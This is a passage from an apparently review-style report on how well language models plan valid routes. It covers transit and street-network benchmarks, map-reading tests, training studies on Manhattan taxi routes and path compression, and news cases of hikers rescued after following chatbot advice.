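The models needed much less data to produce connected routes than to choose the reference route. Trained on 6.25% of the route searches, the 4-billion-parameter model had a connectivity rate of 94.0%. Training on the full set raised this by 3 points and exact matches by 21 points, from 49.9% to 71.0%. Even the smallest training set included all the descriptions of lines and stations, which might explain why the connectivity rate was high with so few route searches. But another version skipped the training stage that contained the descriptions and learned from about a quarter of the route searches, rewritten as questions and answers. Its connectivity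 rate was 97.3%, so a model can apparently learn the connections from routes alone.

The models trained on Manhattan taxi rides showed that high connectivity does not prove a model has learned the network correctly. The coordinates-only test is better evidence here because it also checks whether the route serves the right places. Without place names, the version trained only on questions and answers kept a connectivity rate of 97.0%, but its share of exact matches fell from 74.9% to 66.1%. The share fell by less than two points for the models that had gone through both stages of training.

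A trained model can also become out of date as the network changes. The 4-billion-parameter model cannot suggest a station that opened after its training, because its vocabulary has no token for it, and it gets no information about lines closed for repairs. It still did just as well on 70,000 questions from about three months after the main test, with a connectivity rate of 97.1%. It is also unclear whether the method would work elsewhere. Connectivity in Beijing barely changed when the researchers left the city out of fine-tuning, but the earlier training had still included its network. Guo and colleagues write that the routes are not guaranteed to be valid, and that a real service would need to check them and have a fallback.

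### General models with suggestions from a routing engine

General-purpose models can do nearly as well without special training if a routing engine does the search. Guo and colleagues let the same six models call the transit service of Amap, a navigation company, which returned several possible routes for each trip. On the same 1,000 questions, the models' connectivity rates rose from 45.0–75.5% to 96.5–98.3%, almost eliminating the differences between them. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 48.1% to 96.5%.

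Three of the models also took the 10,000-question test with complete station lists. With the engine's suggestions, Gemini gave connected routes for 96.7% of the questions, GPT-5.4 for 97.2% and Claude for 98.1%. The best trained model's rate was 97.9%, practically the same as Claude's. All of Claude's and Gemini's connected routes also began and ended near the right places, compared with 98.9% for the trained model.

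These scores were below 100% even though the engine's suggestions were supposed to be connected already. The models may have made mistakes copying a list of stations or combining parts of two suggestions. Some of the engine's live results may also have differed from the fixed version of the network that the program used for checking. The paper doesn't separate these causes. Trials with other routing engines and with programs that check the model's answer can help show how much of the remaining error is avoidable.

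All of the paper's authors work for Amap, which belongs to Alibaba, and they disclose this as a competing interest. Amap supplied the route searches, the reference routes and the engine that suggested the candidates. Each reference was the route that Amap had ranked first and the user had then chosen. An exact match therefore measures agreement with Amap's ranking. This favors models that trained on Amap's routes or saw its suggestions.

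It also means that a program returning the engine's first suggestion would have matched every reference at the time of the original search. The best model with access to the suggestions matched 74.4% on the 1,000-question test, and the best trained model matched 73.7% on the larger one. The paper gives no score for the engine alone, so its claim that the trained models match the quality of "tool-augmented" language models does not show that they match a conventional route planner.

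The connectivity results depend less on Amap's preferences because a connection either exists or it doesn't, but the list of connections also came from Amap. The company has released the data and the scoring program, so other researchers can repeat the test.

### The Mount Shasta rescue

In late August 2026, three novice hikers planned a climb of Mount Shasta, a volcano in northern California, with the help of Google's Gemini. According to ABC7 Chicago's *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), they left their camp at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and reached the summit at about 7 p.m., seven hours after the turnaround time the sheriff's office recommends. They came down in the dark, wandered off the route into a steep canyon and spent the night there. One of them had injured a knee. Rangers reached them in the morning.

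The sheriff's office said that Gemini's advice called for far less food and water than the group needed. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) reports that the climbers told rangers the advice also favored simple carbohydrates over fats because fats take too long to digest. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the chatbot's estimate was eight hours, but the climb took 16. If so, the group packed for a much shorter day, which may explain part of the shortage.

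The group was on the Clear Creek route, and none of these reports describes a trail that doesn't exist. Rangers at the Mt. Shasta Avalanche Center call the route the easiest climb to the summit but warn of real hazards, especially for people who leave it. Two people died on it in August and September 2025. The group left the route themselves, after dark, and the phone they were using for navigation had stopped working, according to dev.ua. They had also planned the trip with YouTube and the hiking app AllTrails, so it is hard to say how much Gemini contributed to the outcome. They said afterwards that they had relied too much on AI and too little on their own judgment.

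### A shortcut in the Tatra Mountains

In the Polish case, the route itself was too difficult for the hikers. In early July 2026, two Lithuanians on their way to the Five Lakes Valley in the Tatra Mountains asked ChatGPT for a faster way there. It directed them to the Świnicka Ławka, a steep and exposed traverse that requires scrambling skills and alpine experience, according to Great Walks' *A.I leads Polish hikers astray* (2026). The hikers had neither, and they got stuck in terrain they could not leave by themselves, as Lrytas' *Lietuvių žygis kalnuose baigėsi gelbėjimo operacija* (2026) reports. A helicopter from the mountain rescue service TOPR picked them up.

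The traverse is real, and experienced climbers use it, so ChatGPT's shortcut could have passed a test that checks only whether each connection exists. Its mistake was to treat all connections as equally suitable for the two people asking. To avoid this, a planner needs data on the difficulty of each section, and must either remove sections that are too hard for the hikers or ask about their experience first. The studies of transit and road networks do not test for this, because any passenger can ride any train.

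The season can also make a route unsuitable. naTemat's *Zapytali AI o trasę w Tatrach. Skończyło się interwencją śmigłowca TOPR* (2026) mentions an experiment in which Polish journalists asked Gemini to plan a November trip on the Slovak side of the Tatras, and cites the plan as one that sounds convincing but is dangerous. Futurism quotes Stephen Hui, who wrote a hiking guidebook, on a similar problem in British Columbia. He found that ChatGPT gave decent directions on popular trails but did worse on obscure ones, and that chatbots have trouble with up-to-date information such as when a mountain top is accessible.

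### What rangers have seen

Only one of the reported cases involves false geography. In *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026), Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger on Mount Shasta, described a man wandering around at a trailhead with an AI-made map that put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. Another visitor put up a tent near a "No Camping" sign and insisted that AI had given permission.

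Peterson also describes the rescue of a 16-year-old from a ledge on Crown Mountain in British Columbia. News stories focused on the teenager's use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help plan the hike. The teenager later said that they had also used Google Maps and AllTrails. Peterson does not say what Claude advised or whether the advice was wrong.

These cases don't show how often chatbot directions fail, because nobody knows how many people followed them and arrived safely. Reporters are also more likely to write about a rescue involving AI than an ordinary one. The two Lithuanians were among 55 people TOPR helped in the first week of July, according to Diena.lt's *Lenkijos kalnuose teko gelbėti lietuvius, kurie pasikliovė dirbtiniu intelektu*, and few of the others made international news.

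The number of such cases will probably grow even if the advice doesn't get worse. At Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of visitors who reported using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. If a quarter of visitors use AI, about a quarter of the people who need rescuing will have used it, even if it has no effect on their safety. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare how often similar hikers with and without AI advice get into trouble.

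Rescues had not increased overall by October 2026. Meyers told Jefferson Public Radio that this was the first year with incidents involving AI on Mount Shasta, and that only the one in August had required a rescue. Rangers there carry out about a dozen rescues a year, and 2026 looked like an average year. In Wyoming, search and rescue teams had received 312 calls in 2026 when Peterson's article appeared in late October, compared with 377 in all of 2024 and 466 in all of 2025.

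## Tests on real networks when the model is given the map

Other tests on real places include a map in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall the streets or stations. Real street maps are harder to read than the small artificial networks of earlier tests because their connections are irregular and describing a single neighbourhood can take more than 10,000 tokens.

### Filling in the missing part of a journey

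*Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2025) asks models to fill in gaps in real journeys. Its dataset, GLOBALTRACE, has 4,095 journeys of 500 metres to 30 kilometres, including hikes, drives, walks and bicycle rides. People recorded them by GPS and shared them on OpenStreetMap, a public map maintained by volunteers. The researchers made two versions of each journey, one with a short gap and one with a longer gap. The test set has 569 journeys.

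The models worked in two stages. In the first, the prompt gave the two ends of the gap, its length, the mode of travel, and the traveller's speed and direction before and after. It also described the roads in a rectangle around the gap, giving each road's ID number, type, compass direction and the roads it meets. The model chose a sequence of roads and named the intersection where each step ended. In the second stage, it received the exact shape of the chosen roads and wrote out coordinates along them. A bad result could come from choosing the wrong roads or from writing poor coordinates for the right ones, and the researchers scored the stages separately.

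| Model | Roads connected | Roads that were on the map | Match with the traveller's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.2% | 99.8% | 63.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 99.7% | 58.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.5% | 99.8% | 57.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.8% | 99.3% | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.8% | 98.6% | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6% | 99.8% | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 55.2% | 97.8% | 51.9 |

The models almost never invented a road. Nearly all their invalid steps joined two real roads that do not meet. These models date from 2025 and most are chat models, so current reasoning models would probably do better.

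The paper gives two definitions of the first column, where GPT-4.1 scores 76.2%. The main text defines it as the share of test cases in which all the model's roads were connected, but an appendix defines it as the share of consecutive pairs of roads that were connected. GPT-4.1's routes averaged 4.2 steps, with about three joins between them. Under the appendix's definition, if each join independently had a 76.2% chance of being valid, about 44% of routes would be connected throughout.

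Most of the breaks were short, partly because many of the missing stretches were only a few hundred metres long. If the main text is right, 24% of GPT-4.1's routes had a break of some kind. The routes averaged 0.07 gaps of more than 200 metres, so at most 7% had a gap that long. The map may also have caused some failures, because the researchers retrieved stations and platforms but no tracks for train journeys, which made up about 6% of the test set.

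A model's own check of its route may not help much. In one example in the paper, the model fills a 279-metre gap in a bicycle ride with three cycleways and adds a note that all the roads are connected. The map excerpt does not list the third cycleway among the roads that meet the second, so unless the excerpt is incomplete, the route contains an invalid step that the model's check missed.

### Matching a real traveller's route

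The last column of the table shows how closely the model's route followed the one the traveller took. The score combines the share of the traveller's points within 10 metres of the model's route with the share of the model's points within 10 metres of the traveller's route, using the same formula as the F1 score in Graphwalks. Google Maps scored 65.0, slightly above GPT-4.1's 63.3.

The scores don't show that GPT-4.1 was almost as reliable as Google Maps, which lost points largely because people don't always take the route it recommends, especially when walking or hiking for pleasure. In one case, Google Maps kept to the permitted direction of a road while the person walked along a parallel path. GPT-4.1 was also given the length of the missing stretch and the direction the traveller had been heading, which an ordinary request for directions does not include.

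An invalid route can also get a high score. A straight line across the gap ignores the streets, yet it scored 65.7 on the short gaps, higher than six of the seven language models did. On the longer gaps it scored only 25.0, compared with 58.1 for GPT-4.1 and 60.0 for Google Maps. The longer gaps are therefore a better test of route planning, but the score still measures how closely a route matches a single person's choice.

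The two halves of the score give some indirect evidence about loops. GPT-4.1's routes covered 79.0% of the travellers' points, but only 59.3% of its own points lay near the travellers' routes. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 80.7% and 40.9%. Truong and colleagues explain that such routes cover most of the true path but add spurs, loops or side streets, though they do not count the loops. Some of the excess may also come from the second stage, since a model that writes coordinates past a junction adds a spur even if it chose the right roads.

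The models scored lower in some parts of the world even when given the local map. GPT-4.1 averaged 65.2 in Europe and 35.7 in the Middle East, where the test set has 30 journeys. The paper also reports low scores for Africa, but these come from only two journeys, too few to generalize from.

### Which form of the map worked best

Truong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same areas in several formats, using a separate set of journeys.

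| What the prompt contained | Match with the traveller's route | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 39.9 | 780 |
| Raw map data, coordinates in one stage | 42.3 | 23,655 |
| Raw map data, two stages | 45.2 | 25,947 |
| Connections and road shapes, two stages | 53.1 | 19,920 |
| Connections only, two stages | 52.3 | 12,892 |
| Connections and directions, two stages | 58.7 | 10,708 |

The raw data brought little improvement, even though it contained everything needed to work out the connections. It stores each road as a record with a list of numbered points. In the paper's sample, two roads meet, but neither record lists the other road, so the model has to find the point they share, number 1911020646. To find all the roads that meet a given road, the model has to compare that road's list with every other list. The third format from the bottom already lists the connections explicitly.

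Removing road shapes shortened the prompt by a third and barely changed the score. Adding each road's compass direction raised the score by 6.4 points, probably because it helped the model choose roads that led toward the destination. However, that prompt was shorter than the one without directions, so something else about the format must have changed too.

These results agree with the small artificial tests in which listing each node's neighbours helped chat models on long paths. The comparison measures only how well the models' routes matched the traveller's, so it does not show how much each format reduced invalid edges.

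### Street descriptions in Münster and Hamburg

A map can also be given to a model as plain sentences. In *Bilateral Spatial Reasoning about Street Networks*, Moratz, Daute and colleagues (2025) begin by asking GPT-4o, which had no street data, for walking directions from Münster's central station to Hafenweg, a nearby street. It sent the walker out of the station onto "Willy-Brandt-Allee", which does not exist in Münster, and then toward the city center, away from the destination. Later steps used real streets that do not connect. The last step was a turn onto Hafenweg, but a walker could not have reached it by following the directions.

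The researchers then gave models a description of the local streets. They treated each section of a street as a line with a start and an end, and recorded which side other streets joined it on. A program turned these records into sentences such as "Roosens Weg then branches off to the right." A model could follow one street in order, note where another branched off, and look up that street's entry.

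Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o each answered 40 questions with and without the descriptions, and the researchers marked the answers by hand. All 120 answers given without the descriptions failed, while 75 of the 120 given with them (62.5%) succeeded. With the descriptions, Gemini got 28 right, Claude 26 and GPT-4o 21.

The success rate was 87% in Hamburg and 38% in Münster. The Hamburg description covered 38 streets and the routes averaged 899 metres, while the Münster description covered 128 streets and the routes averaged 1,272 metres. Moratz and colleagues suspect that longer routes made the task harder, but the larger number of streets could have had the same effect, and two cities are too few to tell which mattered more.

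The experiment also doesn't show how much the left and right turns helped, because every description gave them together with the street names and connections. Correct names and connections might account for most of the gain.

### Reversing a route

Reversing a set of directions seems easier than planning a new route, because the directions already contain the answer. Suppose a walker heads east for 300 metres, then turns left and walks north for 200 metres. To return, the walker heads south for 200 metres, then turns right and walks west for 300 metres. The model has to reverse the order of the stretches, replace the starting direction, and swap left and right.

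*TurnBack* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could reverse walking routes, using 36,000 routes in 12 cities, including Toronto and Cape Town. The models received turn-by-turn directions with coordinates and nearby landmarks. A program then followed their reversed directions on a street map and checked whether they ended within 20 metres of the original starting point. The table gives the share of routes that did so for selected models.

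| Model | Easy (4.6 turns on average) | Medium (7.8 turns) | Hard (13.2 turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| o3 | 12.3% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.4% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.1% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

No model exceeded 0.9% on the hard routes. According to the paper's conclusion, all results on easy routes were below 12%, but the paper's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are higher.

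One common mistake was to swap the direction words line by line. In the example above, "turn left and walk 200 metres" becomes "turn right and walk 200 metres" as the first instruction. The walker then has no starting direction, and the right turn comes before the wrong stretch of the route. Luo and colleagues report that 4% to 16% of failures came from directions without a usable first step. They worded their prompt to discourage word swapping so that models would reason about the positions instead. This may have kept some models from using a correct mechanical method.

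Models also made errors about their position. Given directions to go west for 100 metres, then turn right and go 300 metres, GPT-4o placed the end southwest of the start, although it lies to the northwest. In a manual check of 100 routes at each difficulty level, GPT-4o got the final direction wrong for 32% of the easy routes and 85% of the hard ones.

The program that followed the directions correctly rebuilt 90% to 96% of routes from the original directions in three cities, so its own errors can explain only a small part of the failures. But it would follow a wrong turn that a person might notice from a street sign and correct. It also connected the points with a routing engine, which keeps the route on real streets. The return rate therefore measures whether the directions lead to the right place and does not count invalid edges.

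Adding a picture of the street map raised GPT-4o's return rate from 6.4% to 43.7% on 200 easy routes in Toronto. The two figures may not come from the same 200 routes, because the similarity score without the picture is identical to GPT-4o's average over all 12 cities. Even so, differences between cities are unlikely to explain such a large gain.

### Reading transit maps from pictures

When the map is a picture, the model first has to work out which stations lie on which line. In *ReasonMap*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected detailed transit maps of 30 cities and tested models on 312 questions about 11 of them. The model names the lines to take and the stations where each ride begins and ends. A program checks the start and destination, whether each station is on the named line, and whether each ride begins where the previous one ended. A valid route passes even if it is longer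 than necessary, so the score is close to full-path accuracy. Harder questions count for up to three times as much as easy ones, and answers in the wrong format count as failures.

OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 63.0% on questions that covered only the lines and stations where the rider boards and leaves, and 59.1% on longer questions that also covered the stops in between. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.1% on the shorter questions and 29.9% on the longer ones.

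To separate misreading the map from bad planning, Feng and colleagues replaced the map image with a text version of each line and its stations. They also ran some models with no map. These are the results for the shorter questions.

| Model | No map | Picture | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 21.5% | 43.1% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 41.2% | 82.4% |
| Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro | 13.7% | 34.2% | 81.2% |
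| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 11.8% | 12.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

For the stronger models, most failures came from misreading the picture. The text version eliminated about 90% of Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro's failures and 70% of GPT-4o's. The two small models gained little or nothing from the picture and still failed most questions with the text, so they had trouble with both reading the picture and planning the route.

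The text version also made planning easier because it grouped the stations by line. For 58% of the questions, both stations are on the same line, so the model only has to find that line. A score of 95% therefore does not show that a model could plan a trip with several changes of train equally well.

The models rarely misread station names. More often, they confused lines with similar colors or put a station on the wrong line. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, for example, placed Los Angeles's Hollywood/Highland station on the A Line instead of the B Line, and the rest of its plan failed as a result. On the Rome map, Skywork-R1V-38B correctly placed Ponte Mammolo on Line B but overlooked the direct ride to the next station and looked for a transfer. Feng and colleagues classify this as a reasoning error, although the model may also have missed the connection on the map.

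More reasoning did not always help. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking scored 5.5% with the picture, less than half the score of the version that answered directly. The thinking model sometimes found the correct line, then changed its answer while checking it.

### Drawing a path on a picture

Maps of zoos, malls and parks often have no lines or station lists that a route can refer to. *Can Large Vision Language Models Read Maps Like a Human?* (2025) introduced MapBench, which has more than 1,600 questions about 100 such maps and asks for written directions between landmarks. *MapTrace* (Panagopoulou, Purohit and colleagues, 2025) used 96 of these maps but had the model draw the route as a series of coordinates instead.

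The reported "success rates" of 98.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro measure how often the program could read an answer's coordinates and compare them with the correct path. The route doesn't have to be valid, so a line that runs straight through a building can count as a success.

The other measure is the distance between the model's line and a path drawn by a person, adjusted for the size of the map. Training on about 20,000 paths across artificial maps lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average distance from 1.29 to 0.87. A simple program that picks out walkways by their color averaged 0.79, better than any of the models, but it produced a usable line for only 73.4% of questions. Neither measure shows how many lines stayed on the walkways.

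### Map pictures in 2026

*MapReason-OSM* (Venkatanarayanan and Isaac, 2026) contains 6,000 questions based on maps of ten American city centers, with each area drawn at two scales. In the routing tasks, the model lists labelled markers in order, and a program compares the answer with a hidden street network. Some routes have to obey one-way arrows, avoid stairs or go around a closed road. The researchers left out questions that a model could answer correctly while ignoring the restriction.

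In one study, seven models, including two frontier models, could read the maps and plan simple routes. They did little better than chance when they had to choose the location with the shortest total travel distance to several other places. In these questions, the location that looked closest in the picture was never the right answer. The models' answers also often changed with the scale of the map, even though both versions showed all the markers needed. Since the streets and the question stayed the same, this suggests a problem with reading the picture. The errors in choosing a location are harder to classify, because a model might misjudge the length of a road or add up the distances wrongly.

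Training can substantially improve how well a model plans routes from pictures of maps. In *RLHarness*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model metro maps together with tables of stations and travel costs. They trained it with written rules for solving the task, rewrote the rules after studying its new mistakes, and trained it again. Its accuracy rose from 16.25% to 62.00% on metro maps and from 27.50% to 50.00% on tourist maps.

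One of the new rules required the model to check for skipped stations. On a trip from Chai Wan to Tai Koo in Hong Kong, the model had left out the stop at Heng Fa Chuen, and the checking program rejected the whole route. By the strict definition, a step that skips a station is an invalid edge. A passenger following the plan would still arrive, because the train passes through the missing station. An accuracy of 62% on such a test may therefore understate how many of the routes a passenger could use.

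## Experiments that train a model on routes through one network

A model can also learn a network from example routes, with no map in the prompt. The transit models trained on millions of route searches learned this way, and nearly all their routes were connected. Other researchers have trained smaller models on a single network to find out what the models learn about it and when that knowledge fails.

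### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers (the type of neural network behind large language models) only on directions through Manhattan, without a map. The researchers took pickup and drop-off points from taxi records and computed routes between them on a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave the start, the destination and a series of compass directions, such as north or southwest, one for each street along the way.

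The researchers used three sets of training routes: shortest paths, "noisy" shortest paths, and random walks through the streets. For the noisy paths, they first altered the street lengths at random to imitate traffic.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion |

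All three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for pairs of places that had not occurred together in training, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. Almost every turn was legal. A probe could read the current intersection from the models' internal activations in 91% to 99% of cases.

These figures apply to trips like those in the taxi data. When Vafa and colleagues drew the start and destination at random from all of Manhattan, the shortest-path model produced valid routes 75% of the time, the noisy model 65% and the random-walk model 80%.

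### Testing knowledge of the streets

A model can make legal moves without tracking its position. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Many corners in a street grid also allow the same turns. The researchers therefore designed two tests that examine several upcoming turns.

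The compression test checks whether the model treats a position the same way regardless of the route taken to reach it. Suppose two taxis are going to the same hotel. One drives north and then east, the other drives east and then north, and both reach the same corner. From there, the same directions are legal for both. The test has the model generate 30 continuations of one route, then checks whether the model gives every turn in them a probability of at least 1% after the other route. A single turn below 1% counts as a failure.

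The distinction test checks whether the model tells different positions apart. It looks for series of up to five turns that are legal from one position but not from another. For example, "east, east, north" may be legal from one corner and impossible from another because a street ends. Recall is the share of the real differences that appear in the model's behaviour, and precision is the share of the differences in the model's behaviour that are real.

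| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The random-walk model could tell almost all positions apart, but half the time it treated the same position as two different ones when different routes led there. Compression measures whether a model avoids this error. The model scored 100% on it when the test looked only at the next turn, so the inconsistencies appeared only in later turns.

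The low scores of the other two models partly reflect their training. A model trained only on efficient routes can be expected to give a legal but wasteful turn a probability below 1%, which the tests interpret as the model ruling that turn out as impossible.

### The map implied by the routes

Vafa and colleagues also used 6,400 routes from each model to try to draw the map that would make that model's routes possible. Their program drew the real streets a route followed until the first impossible turn. There it added a new street, choosing the one that let the route continue for as long as possible. New streets were limited to half a mile or a mile in length, depending on the version.

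The resulting maps contained streets that could not exist. Some were labeled as leaving an intersection to the northwest but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers across several blocks.

The map drawn from the model's routes might have been just as inaccurate if the model had a correct map and only made occasional mistakes. To test this, the researchers changed one direction in some correct routes, so that the share of invalid routes matched the model's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. However, each altered route had only one error, while the model's invalid routes may have had several, which could explain part of the difference.

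### What happened after a detour

The detour test addresses whether these gaps matter to a driver. A program sometimes replaced the model's next turn with a randomly chosen legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination, and the model had to continue from the new position. The table shows the share of valid routes by the probability of a detour at each turn.

| Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
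|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes of that length would include one. The share of valid routes fell by almost as much, so a single detour was probably enough to invalidate most of the routes in which it occurred.

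The random-walk model handled detours because its training routes often strayed from the direct path and showed many ways to continue from there. Right after a detour, a taxi's position and previous turns don't match any shortest route to its destination, so the shortest-path model had no examples of how to continue.

The random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-path model and had about 30 times as many training routes. But the noisy model was as large as the random-walk model and had ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model, yet it coped worse with random detours than the shortest-path model did, so more routes of nearly the same kind evidently didn't help. The board game Othello gave a similar result. When a program replaced 1% of moves with random legal ones, 99% of the games produced by a model trained on randomly generated games were still valid, compared with 66%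 for a model trained on championship games.

The random-walk model was more robust, but its routes contained about 60% more directions than the shortest-path model's for the 6,400 random trips used to draw the maps. Some of the extra length may have been loops, but the paper does not count them.

### Changing one step in a simulated city

Xia and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulated city, a grid of roads 1 km apart and 100 km long with 1,024 named places. They trained a model with half a billion parameters, first on the distance and compass direction between pairs of places, and then on fastest routes written as directions, such as going east on one road for 3 km and then north on another.

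The first stage taught the model the layout well. After training on 80% of the pairs, its distance estimates for the rest were off by 0.11% on average, and a probe could locate places to within about 1.2 km.

This knowledge only partly carried over to routes. The model's routes between places missing from its training routes ended about 10 km from the right place. A model trained without the first stage began and ended its routes about 50 km from the right places, roughly the distance between two random points in the city. Yet 88% of that model's steps passed the paper's valid-road measure, which checks each step against the current position.

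The researchers then took 10,000 routes that the model had planned correctly, changed one important step, and let the model continue.

| Change | Next road was valid | Later roads were valid | Distance from destination at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different road | 11.9% | 62.7% | 27 km |
| Different distance | 58.8% | 77.7% | 20 km |
| Opposite direction | 43.6% | 74.9% | 56 km |

The model recovered better at junctions where the training routes often turned. It had some information about its position, since a probe could read its coordinates at each step of a route with an average error of about 3 km. But with a junction every kilometre, coordinates that imprecise can't determine which road comes next. Some of the error may come from the probe itself.

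### Joining parts of different routes

A model can fail even without a detour if the trip requires joining parts of routes that never occurred together in training. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a mathematical analysis of a simple transformer.

To choose the next node, a planner needs two tables. One records adjacency, meaning which nodes are a single step apart. The other records reachability, meaning from which nodes it is possible to get to each destination. In the simplified model, the score of a possible next node $k$ is the sum of an entry from each:

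$$\text{score}(k) = M_{\text{current},\,k} + V_{\text{destination},\,k}.$$

The entry in table $M$ should be high if an edge leads from the current node to $k$, and the entry in table $V$ should be high if the destination can be reached from $k$. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single layer can store both tables in full for any network, but that training it to predict the next node fills them in only partly. The model learns an edge if it appears in a training route. It learns that a destination can be reached from a node only if that node appeared after the starting node on a training route to that destination.

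Suppose the training routes are A–B and B–C–D, and the model has to get from A to D. If each entry counts as 1 when the model has learned it and 0 when it hasn't, the scores for the first step are as follows.

| Next node | Known edge from A | Known to lead to D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B is the right choice, but in training it has only appeared as the start of a route to D, so its score doesn't reflect that it leads there. All three nodes have the same score. If the model picks C, it produces A–C–D, which contains an invalid edge. Real models' scores are less tidy, but the same confusion arises.

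More training on the same routes cannot fix this. Next-token training rewards a model for matching how often each node follows another in the examples, and learning that B leads to D would not help the model predict any of them.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on random networks of 100 to 500 nodes. The models found a valid path more than 90% of the time if the start, or one of its neighbours, had appeared partway along a training route to the destination. If only a neighbour's neighbour had appeared there, as in the example, accuracy dropped to about 60%. Deeper models had the same difficulty. Accuracy also fell as the networks grew, partly because the models represented each node with only 120 numbers, which limited their capacity.

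A test can easily miss the problem. Wang and colleagues' models reached nearly 100% accuracy on a version of Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, in which each of the 73 arrangements of four blocks was a node. None of the test questions required joining routes in this way.

The analysis also suggests why random walks worked so well in Manhattan. A random walk passes through many intersections that no efficient route to the same destination would use, so it fills in more of the reachability table.

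Zhong and colleagues tried a different remedy, training the model to predict several nodes ahead instead of one. Suppose another training route is X–Y–C–D. At X, the model now has to predict C, two steps ahead, as well as Y. This training gives every node with a known edge to C, including B, a higher score for leading to D. From A, B now has the highest score, 2. The method improved path-finding on artificial networks and in Blocksworld. It can also teach the model false edges, because the same adjustment strengthens a connection from X to B that may not exist. In their experiments, the benefit outweighed this risk.

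### Stops that disappear with more training

A model that has learned a network well can get worse if training continues. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers on shortest paths through artificial networks of 1,000 nodes and tested them on held-out paths. A path counted as correct only if all its edges existed. The networks consisted of communities, and the probability of an edge between two nodes depended on whether they were in the same community. The last column of the table gives approximate values derived from these probabilities.

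| Number of communities | After 1 round of training | After 7 rounds | After 49 rounds | Edges per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 68 |
| 50 | 96.7% | 97.8% | 89.8% | 21 |
| 100 | 95.2% | 95.9% | 85.1% | 11 |
| 100, with more edges between them | 96.2% | 97.0% | 83.1% | 21 |

In most of the new errors, the model skipped nodes, jumping to one a few steps ahead, most often three. Dai and colleagues call this path compression. Adding layers did not prevent it, and models built like Qwen-2 and Mixtral behaved the same way.

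They explain it by what the model sees during training. Nodes a few steps apart also occur near each other in the routes, so the model may come to confuse "soon after" with "next". In their simplified account, the chance of moving from X to a node $k$ is

$$P(k \mid X) = \lambda_1 T_{Xk} + \lambda_2 (T^2)_{Xk},$$

where $T_{Xk}$ is the chance of getting from X to $k$ in one random step, $(T^2)_{Xk}$ is the chance of getting there in two, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ add up to 1.

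In a network with one-way edges X→Y→Z and no edge from X to Z, one step from X always leads to Y, and two steps always lead to Z. If the weights for one and two steps are 0.7 and 0.3, the model has a 70% chance of moving to Y and a 30% chance of jumping to Z. If it instead always picks the most likely node, it gets the route right.

If X instead has edges to five nodes like Y, each with two exits, one of which leads to Z, the 70% is split five ways and each correct next node gets 14%. Half of all two-step walks from X end at Z, so Z gets half of the 30%, or 15%. The invalid jump to Z is now the most likely move, even though the weights are the same. Invalid jumps are therefore most likely to go to nodes that many paths lead to, and in the experiments the models did increasingly jump to nodes with many outgoing edges.

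This shows how shortcuts can arise, but not why they increase with training. The increase would require $\lambda_2$ to grow, and Dai and colleagues assume the weights instead of measuring them. They also conclude that networks with many communities are more vulnerable, because the model jumps over the nodes that link one community to the next. However, the networks in the table with many communities also had far fewer edges per node, so sparseness could explain much of the difference. Street networks are even sparser; Manhattan's has about two streets per intersection.

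A short search can usually repair a skipped node, because a real path of a few steps joins the two ends of the gap.

### Old routes that override the prompt

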